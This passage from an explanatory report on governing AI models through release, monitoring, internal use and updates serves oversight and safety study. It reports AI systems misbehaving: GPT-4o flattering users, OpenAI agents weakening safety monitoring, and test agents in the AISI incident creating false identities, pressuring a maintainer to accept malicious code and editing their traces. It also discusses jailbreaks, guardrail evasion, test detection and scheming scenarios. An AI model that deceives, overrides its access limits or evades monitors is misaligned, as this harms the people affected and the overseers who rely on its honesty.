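Three days later, on 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everybody.

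Anthropic thought the problem was minor. When it repeated the tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming work more often. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

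The suspension confirms that a developer can withdraw a hosted model very quickly, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the weights. It also shows that a government can force a developer to reverse a release. Anthropic had planned for two levels of access but could not separate its users in the way the government demanded, so all of them lost access even though the order concerned only some. A developer can prepare for such an order by deciding before launch which groups it may later have to exclude and how it would identify them.

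There was also no agreed way to judge whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things.

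A developer can loosen one restriction and tighten another without changing who has access, as Anthropic did with the later versions. Fable 5.1 allows all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, the kind of task that had led to the suspension less than three months earlier. In other parts of cybersecurity, Anthropic set the classifiers to block more requests that are probably harmless, because the new model was better at hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same two-level arrangement, with expanded application programmes for Mythos.

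### Commercial pressure and rushed testing

Making release a formal decision also concentrates commercial pressure on that moment. The developer has already paid for training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to launch something similar. Testers who find a problem then have to ask for a delay when it is most expensive, and everyone else has a reason to hope they find nothing.

Fable 5 shows some signs of this pressure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. The company doubled the number of people working on the safeguards only in the last month, by moving staff from other teams. It also wrote that it wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly". It achieved much of that speed by accepting restrictions that were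 broader than necessary. Most biology questions went to the older model because the company had not yet learned to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The hurry's immediate harm was mostly to biologists with legitimate questions, and the unfinished British tests are the better reason for concern.

An earlier case shows how a deadline can affect the tests themselves. Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months. A 2024 company review found that it had finished one round three days late to improve the tests. Some tests had still left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and these gaps can make a model look safer than it is. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

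One remedy is to fix the requirements before anyone knows the results, as the Irish guidance recommends and the EU code requires. This works only if the requirements stay fixed, and Anthropic has changed its own repeatedly. In April 2026 it clarified its threshold for automated AI research, in May it revised the one for new biological and chemical weapons, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to both. Some of these changes may well be improvements, but when a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did so to improve the threshold or for its own convenience. A rule that changes don't apply to models already being tested would remove some of that doubt.

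Outside review brings in people who do not profit from the launch. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. After the June suspension, the company also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing of all frontier developers, which would answer the objection that a careful company loses ground to its competitors. Reviewers can relieve the pressure only if they have enough time and a bad result can actually delay the launch. The British institute's short first test of Fable 5 met neither condition very well.

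Developers can also make each release a smaller change, so that less depends on it. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. If testers had found a serious problem in Fable 5.1, customers could have kept using Fable 5, and a delay would have mattered much less than in June.

Smaller steps are also risky because each model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2's modest gains in biology took it over the threshold, but doubts that Anthropic's method would identify in advance the model that does cross it. A developer can partly guard against this by comparing each new version with the last one that went through a full review, not just with its immediate predecessor. Small steps help with open-weight models only until the weights are public.

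## Why is testing before release not enough, and what does monitoring add?

Even a small update can go wrong in a way that no test was designed to catch. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that it expected to be subtle. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and praised almost any idea they had. Continuous monitoring, measuring a system repeatedly or constantly once people are using it, can reveal such faults because it covers what users do in practice. But most of the alarms it raises may be false, and a true alarm helps only if the developer has a way to respond.

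### What tests miss

Developers mostly test models under controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), explains why even rigorous tests of this kind miss problems. A tester might ask a bank's assistant one clear question at a time, while a customer might ask three at once, paste in a letter from another bank and come back to the first question an hour later. The assistant also depends on servers, filters and other programs, which may interact in ways a test of the model alone would not reveal.

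A model can also respond differently to the same prompt, so one good answer does not guarantee another. Suppose it does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. A developer who tests it in 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095). A 95% chance would require about 300,000 test conversations. If the public has 100 million conversations with the model, the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times.

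Some risks arise only after testing. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, point out that people keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to other software or writing better prompts. (Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a different person from the O'Brien who filtered biology out of training data.) Such improvements can spread quickly, whereas a new base model takes months to develop. Other harms take time to appear, such as the effects of job losses in an essential industry.

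Finally, some models can detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is, and repeating the test will not help. A developer can compare the test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, but this works only if the model does not also detect the monitoring.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a GPT-4o update went wrong by making the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of good advice. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

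The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reinforcement learning reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably made the model agree more. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, the results of automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The small number of users who received the new version in OpenAI's A/B test also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but no test used in the release decision measured it.

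Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions justified holding back an update with good results, and it chose to release the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI spent the following two days watching how people used the model and reading their feedback. Meanwhile, users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The fault was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

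The faulty version was therefore in general use for about four days. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). If one in 100,000 of them had acted on seriously bad advice, that would have been 5,000 people.

Monitoring worked quickly here partly because the fault was obvious and OpenAI still had the earlier version ready. A fault that appeared only in conversations about a rare illness might have lasted much longer. The case also reflects the release decision as much as the limits of testing, because sycophancy is measurable and some testers had noticed that something was wrong. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

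Thumbs-up ratings misled OpenAI before the release because they show only that someone liked an answer. Users' complaints after the release helped because they described what was wrong. A developer that monitors only satisfaction scores could be misled in the same way.

### A proof about guardrails

OpenAI could add a test for sycophancy once it knew about the problem. Attackers are harder to prepare for because they change their prompts in response to the defences. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST scientist Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt (one written to get round a system's rules). The final version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

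The argument adapts a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and makes three main assumptions:

- Everything an AI system and its guardrails do is computation.
- A "checker" represents the guardrails. It accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it.
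- Prompts can be of any length. There are then infinitely many unacceptable ones, because an attacker can always lengthen a bad prompt by adding a harmless request about the weather and telling the model to ignore it.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n*, such as a million, and take the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement must be true of infinitely many of them.
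3. Now write a program that searches through the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and outputs that prompt.
4. This search program is short. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, which is 20 for a million, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020.
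5. If the program ever stopped, it would have output a prompt that supposedly only programs of more than a million bits can output. That is a contradiction, so it never stops. The checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any of these prompts, even though it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompt will get past any guardrails, but the proof alone does not quite establish this. The statement it shows to be unprovable is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without computing that length. The article also defines unacceptable prompts as those that the policy blocks. A filter that rejected everything would stop every attack, so the conclusion can hold only for systems that still answer some questions.

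The article also argues, less formally, that language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules to anticipate every way of hiding a harmful request, and this argument supports the practical conclusion better. For example, a historian, a cryptography student or a thief might ask how people break the encryption banks use. Vassilev also cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

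Real systems limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but it is still too large for anyone to list every bad one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens. The article has a second theorem for prompts of limited length.

### The cost of finding a prompt that works

A successful prompt may exist even if no attacker has the resources to find it. Vassilev stresses that the proof does not show how to construct one. In an announcement of the article, NIST quotes Vassilev's aim of making the search require more resources than attackers have.

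Suppose one in 100,000 of an attacker's prompts works and each attempt costs one cent. A successful attack then costs $1,000 on average. If the developer keeps finding and blocking the easier attacks until only one prompt in ten million works, the average cost rises to $100,000. A system can become much safer this way without ever becoming immune.

Monitoring makes attacks even harder because failed attempts leave traces. If the developer closes any account after 50 blocked attempts, an attacker who needs 100,000 attempts will need about 2,000 accounts instead of one. The attacker could avoid some of this by practising on an open-weight model, where the developer cannot see the failures. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which users of a leaked model work out how to defeat the filters of a more powerful one.

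Vassilev recommends that testers keep looking for new attacks, developers update the guardrails after each discovery, and organisations prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. When a weakness is found in one company's system, attackers often soon exploit it in another's. The results of a security test before release therefore need an expiry date, because the test measures resistance to the attacks known at the time.

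### What organisations monitor, and where the gaps are

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025. They had 33 participants from US government agencies, 26 invited outside experts, and 157 people from a wider group that included AI developers, deployers and academics. Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' comments, together with passages from 87 papers, into six kinds of monitoring. The table gives one difficulty they found with each kind.

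| Kind of monitoring | What it asks | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable sets of correct answers to compare with |
| Operation | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Little research on how users and systems influence each other |
| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Models that may hide bad behaviour |
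| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Harm spread so thinly that no single incident reveals it |

Monitoring functionality requires preparation, even though it sounds like the easiest of these to monitor. Suppose an update to the underlying model makes the bank's assistant slightly worse at explaining fees. To notice this, the bank needs a record of how well the assistant did before, a rule for how large a decline matters, and correct answers to a sample of real questions, which are slow and expensive to write. Workshop participants reported gaps in all three.

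The flattering GPT-4o update belongs under human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which paid relatively more attention to security. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected human factors. If so, monitoring may be weakest for the kind of fault that OpenAI's tests missed.

The security problem is harder, because a model might behave well only when its inputs suggest that someone is watching. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

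Every kind of monitoring lacks widely trusted standards for what to measure, how to measure it and what to do about an anomaly. Participants also asked whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous. Deployers also lack information about the models they use. Rao and colleagues mention an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A bank that rents a model through an API is in much the same position as that team.

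The report is a good guide to what worried specialists in the first half of 2025. It does not measure how common each problem is, and some of the gaps may have narrowed since.

### A thousand false alarms for every real one

Harmful conversations are rare, so they are hard to find even with an accurate detector. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of 100 million conversations is harmful, and that a good detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

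| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 99,900,000 |

Only 90 of about 100,090 alarms are real, or one in 1,112. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When *b* is much smaller than *f*, most alarms are false however high *d* is.

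If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 8,300 hours. A company that has 100 million conversations a day would need more than 1,000 people doing this full-time. They would also see so few real cases that they might start dismissing alarms without reading them properly, a problem known as alert fatigue.

Detecting every harmful conversation would add only ten real cases. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more. At 0.001%, there would be 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 12 would be real. A developer could get a similar result by running a slower, more careful detector on the flagged conversations. If this second detector keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, it leaves 81 real cases and 1,000 false alarms. But the two detectors must make different mistakes. If both flag crime fiction as planning a crime, the second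 check will remove few of those false alarms.

Looking at accounts instead of single conversations can help even more. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from five million accounts with 20 each, and the 100 harmful ones come from 20 attackers with five each. If the developer investigates every account with at least three alarms, it will very probably find all 20 attackers, and only about six innocent accounts will reach three alarms by chance. Real results would be worse, because a novelist or a security researcher may set off the detector repeatedly, and a careful attacker will use many accounts.

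The right response depends on how certain the developer is that a conversation is harmful. Wrongly refusing one answer in 1,000 is annoying but may be acceptable, whereas closing 100,000 accounts to stop 90 harmful conversations would not be.

### From an alarm to a correction

O'Brien and colleagues borrow their procedure from how cybersecurity teams handle incidents. Analysts first determine whether an alarm is a real incident, an approved activity such as a security test, or a mistake. They rank the real incidents by potential harm and pass serious ones to someone with the authority to act. The team can also use false alarms to adjust the detector.

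The developer has to decide in advance what evidence will trigger action. In O'Brien and colleagues' example, the threat is that a model makes it easier to design a biological weapon. The threshold is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or has used similar abilities of the model to design a harmless organism. If such evidence appears, the company calls an emergency meeting. It restricts the model to approved users whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to an older model until it has fixed the problem.

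O'Brien and colleagues divide deployment corrections into five groups, which a developer can combine.

| Correction | Examples | A case it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain accounts, or admit only approved ones | A known group of attackers |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Mass production of false news |
| Limits on abilities or features | Filter answers, or switch off fine-tuning | Requests for dangerous biological designs |
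| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off other software | A model that proves unreliable in a power grid |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power or destroy it | Severe harm that smaller measures cannot stop |

One of their scenarios shows why the smallest adequate correction is usually best. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which makes AI agents practical for the first time, and new businesses adopt them. Journalists then discover that someone is using agents to destabilise a small country's government, and that other agents are stealing trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying the attackers and adding protections before it lifts the limit again. A complete shutdown would also have stopped the attacks, but it would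 have cut off the emergency services.

Some corrections have to be automatic. A filter must block instructions for making a pathogen before the user receives them, because the developer cannot take them back afterwards. People are better at judging unfamiliar cases, so a developer also needs a way for staff to act when no threshold has been crossed. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line could pull to stop it. An AI company could give several people similar authority, so that a correction does not depend on one executive being available.

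A model becomes harder to withdraw as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Few customers had built anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would be more reluctant to withdraw widely used models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all its users in June 2026, but under a government order. Developers can make withdrawal easier by agreeing with customers on a fallback, such as an older model or a human operator, and by signing contracts that let them impose corrections.

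Ee and colleagues point out that corrections after release depend on thresholds, logs and monitoring, so developers have to prepare for them before release. The ETSI standard permits organisations to store logs without analysing them, but an organisation that does this may not know it has anything to correct.

### What EU law will require

Two articles of the EU's AI Act require providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them and report incidents. These include systems that decide who gets a loan or a job, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. The bank's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because it only answers questions, shows balances and blocks cards.

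Article 72 requires a provider to collect and review data on how its system performs in real use, and to use the results in managing its risks. Article 73, whose text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, requires the provider to tell the national authorities about serious incidents. It must report once it has found a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest permissible date depends on what happened:

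- 15 days after learning of the incident in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of EU law

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate and correct the problem, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. A provider that wants to restore an older version quickly should therefore keep a copy of the faulty one. Once informed, the authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures. Australia's government, by comparison, waited about three months to hear that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal.

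These duties have not yet begun in practice. The general date of application for the Act was 2 August 2026, and Articles 72 and 73 are not among the provisions that lawmakers postponed. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems will apply later. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which sets these dates:

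| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. The Omnibus also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish both, three months before the first systems have to comply.

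Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so some may stay outside the Act's monitoring rules for years. The rules also don't normally cover faults like GPT-4o's sycophancy, because a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system.

### Privacy, cost and open weights

Monitoring can harm users. People discuss their health, their relationships and their employers with chatbots, and the conversations most useful for finding harm are often the most private. Removing names does not always protect people, because the times and details of their activities can identify them. A developer can instead study summaries of many conversations, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio. Rao and colleagues note that more privacy means less detail. A summary might show that many people ask about poisons, but not which of them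 int  end to use one.

Storing conversations for longer helps investigators, but it also gives thieves more to steal. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping ordinary conversations briefly and flagged ones for longer, and by recording every employee who opens them. Even then, people would read harmless conversations that were flagged by mistake. In the example above, they would read about 100,000 of these to find 90 harmful ones.

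Cost also limits monitoring. The organisation has to pay for computing, storage and investigators, and long tasks by AI agents are especially expensive to check. Some workshop participants thought that companies might choose not to monitor. A company that spends heavily on monitoring may find problems it then has to explain, while a less careful competitor avoids this, so companies can have an incentive to monitor less. A limited budget is better used if the most expensive checks are concentrated on functions that could do serious harm, such as running code or moving money.

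None of this works for copies of an open-weight model, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework. The developer can still follow news reports, test new adaptations that people publish and ask users to report problems. These sources depend on someone noticing the harm and choosing to report it, and a criminal running the model privately has no reason to do so.

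## Do AI models pass through the phases in order?

AI models often don't pass through the phases in order. Staff use a model before its release, a test can do harm, a finished model can gain new abilities, and a retired one may still be needed. Returning to an earlier phase, as DevSecOps does for ordinary software, works well for planned updates, but the phases themselves have to change to cover internal use, dangerous tests and retirement.

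### Internal deployment

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, gives it to its own programmers on 5 March and releases it on 1 June. If the safety tests end in late May, they finish before the release but after twelve weeks of internal use. During those weeks the model may have had access to the company's code, computers and unpublished research, which customers would not give it.

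METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release is necessary but not enough. Crash tests for cars and trials of medical devices make sense because the main risk is to the customer. METR compares powerful AI models instead with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers need strong security long before anyone puts the result to use. It describes three dangers:

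- Outsiders may steal the weights.
- Employees may misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model may pursue goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it, and some of this could happen during training.

A company can end the risk from internal use of a model by stopping that use, but the weights still exist and could be stolen. Protection for the weights therefore has to be ready before training produces anything worth stealing.

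METR wants companies to forecast what a model will be able to do and to avoid building one that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, they should test for dangerous abilities before many employees use the model. They should also monitor internal use, publish their rules for it and protect whistleblowers, since outsiders can't see whether a company follows its own rules.

When METR published this argument in January 2025, harmful action by a company's own model was mostly a prediction. By October 2026, OpenAI had reported that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. According to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), risks now emerge earlier, during development, and progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

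In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research expects companies to be the first users of their own most advanced systems. The paper describes two scenarios. In one, a company lets a misaligned model do much of its AI research and loses control of the result. In the other, a few people gain great power from a model that nobody outside the company knows about. Apollo recommends checking for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, from the start of internal use. It also recommends rules on which people and AI systems may use a model and for what purpose, an oversight body, disclosure to selected outsiders, and emergency plans agreed with governments.

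The ETSI standard covers part of this. A company that uses its own model counts as both a developer and a system operator, and its employees count as end-users, so the company must run the required security tests before staff use the model, not just before customers do. These tests concern only security. The EU code covers more risks, but its required report is due when the model goes on the market, which may be months after staff started using it.

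### When a model helps to build the next one

Internal use creates a further problem if the model helps develop its successor. For example, a company might let a model choose which documents to leave out of the next model's training data. If it misses poisoned documents, they stay in that data. A lifecycle drawn for a single model does not show how a mistake during one model's operation can affect the training data of another.

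In November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. One would require developers to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It starts when training ends, so it may not cover the snapshots a developer saves during training.

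Parekh reports that the company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. It has paused the general release of new advanced models too, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Pausing releases does not by itself reduce the dangers METR described, because staff can still use the unreleased models. The 14-day wait and the delay to pre-training address those dangers more directly.

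A wait slows research by less than its full length, because staff can carry on with the older model. If the wait lasts *w* days and the new model would make research *s* times as fast, the delay is

*w*(1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait to use it would set research back by less than five days, and a 90-day wait would set it back by 30.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Six waits would total 84 days but, by the formula above, would delay progress by only about 28. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making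 the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement.

These objections are hard to answer if the wait is meant to slow the whole field. But a wait can also give testers time to examine a model before it influences its successor. For that purpose, whether a bad result can extend the wait matters more than the exact number of days.

A loop in the diagram does not solve the problem of internal deployment, because later evaluation cannot undo what the model has already done. It would be better to define deployment as the first time anyone, including staff, uses a model for real work. Staged deployment would then start with a small group of employees. The developer would assess the risk before these employees use the model, and again before letting it work on the next model.

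### A test that reached real people

In lifecycle models, evaluation is the phase that finds dangers, but one of AISI's tests also created a danger in July 2026. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. Each AI agent had to find a protected piece of data. To see what the models could do at their best, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

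According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts between them. In ten of these, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one attempt.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

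This behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every attempt within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test might have caught the problem days earlier.

The agents used internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, and had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had considered this access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. In some attempts, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but other agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because it had not seemed necessary.

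Nine attempts out of 43 is not a rate to expect elsewhere, because the task was very hard and the usual filters were off. The attempts also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts.

It is not clear what the model took to be real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The team recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise, testers could explain away almost any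 bad result from a simulated test.

AISI published this investigation 87 days after the alarm, so a 14-day wait might be long enough to discover a failure of this kind but probably not to understand it.

### What the incident means for the test phase

AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It stopped its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), after making three changes:

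- It controls internet access more tightly. Open access used to be standard in its hacking tests but no longer is, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes.
- It monitors tests while they run, so that it can flag or block an action in time.
- It has reconsidered how it designs tests, including whether an agent can solve each task in the intended way.

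AISI describes its incident as one of several across the sector, and other governments have drawn similar lessons. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in November 2026, advises testers to work out how an agent could misuse its tools and connections, give the agent only short-lived access, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards.

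Such controls can make a test less realistic, because an agent with no internet access cannot show everything that a criminal could do with the same model. AISI is therefore trying to restrict access without removing all of it. For example, a tester could let an agent download approved tools from real websites but give it simulated copies of everything else.

Lifecycle models usually assign three precautions to systems in use: limited permissions, live monitoring and a tested way to stop them. ETSI's principle on testing covers who should test, what they should look for and whom they should tell. ETSI's rule on separate development environments doesn't mention tests by outside evaluators.

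An arrow from evaluation back to design shows how AISI improved its later tests, but that feedback would not have protected the maintainer in July. Testers should treat a test of a dangerous ability as a small deployment. Whenever the test takes place, someone has to plan it, limit the agent's access, decide whether it is safe to begin, and watch it. Selected organisations had been using Mythos 5 since 9 June, so AISI's test came after the model's first release.

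### Gaining abilities without retraining

A model can become more capable after release even if its weights stay the same. Suppose a developer tests a model with single attempts at a certain kind of programming problem and finds that it solves 10% of them. If a user later lets it try each problem ten times and has a program check each answer, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, provided the attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of success. With 44 attempts it is 99%.

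*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews ways to improve a model after its initial training, including better prompts, access to tools, and programs that divide a task into steps. The team compared these methods by estimating how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. When a method involved fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

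These are old estimates from published results, and developers now build several of the methods into their products. The remaining gains may be smaller or larger. A test result still describes a model together with the tools and methods the testers used, so it can become outdated when those improve.

### When an update needs new tests

Updates are easier to manage, because someone decides to make them. ETSI recommends testing a major update as if it were a new version of the model. However, its standard does not define "major", and the developer may not know in advance whether an update is major. OpenAI expected one update to GPT-4o to be subtle, but it made the model flatter its users.

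ETSI is stricter about settings. If a new or changed setting creates security risks at any stage of the lifecycle, developers and operators must include it in their threat modelling and risk management. For example, a bank that lets its customer assistant open attachments must consider how an attacker might use them, even though the model hasn't changed. The bank must also tell customers before it updates the model.

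Repeating every test after every update takes time, and a company may respond by putting off useful repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way round this for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on it for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

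- The description of modifications lists the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the new version and release it. It also sets the results that the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

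### A medical example

Suppose a program checks adults' chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves likely cases to the top of the radiologist's list. The manufacturer expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so its plan allows it to retrain the program once a year on images from those scanners.

Before each release, the manufacturer has to test the new version on 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs that it did not use in training. Of these, 100 come from portable scanners. The new version must not miss more cases than the old one, either overall or on either type of scanner. A similar rule limits false alarms on healthy lungs. One year the results look like this:

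| Type of scanner | X-rays of collapsed lungs | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 300 | 17 | 4 |
| Portable | 100 | 7 | 12 |
| Both | 400 | 24 | 16 |

The new version misses a third fewer cases overall but does worse on portable scanners, which hospitals often use for patients who are too ill to move. A company that looked only at the total would release it, but under the plan the manufacturer has to keep the old version in use while it improves the new one.

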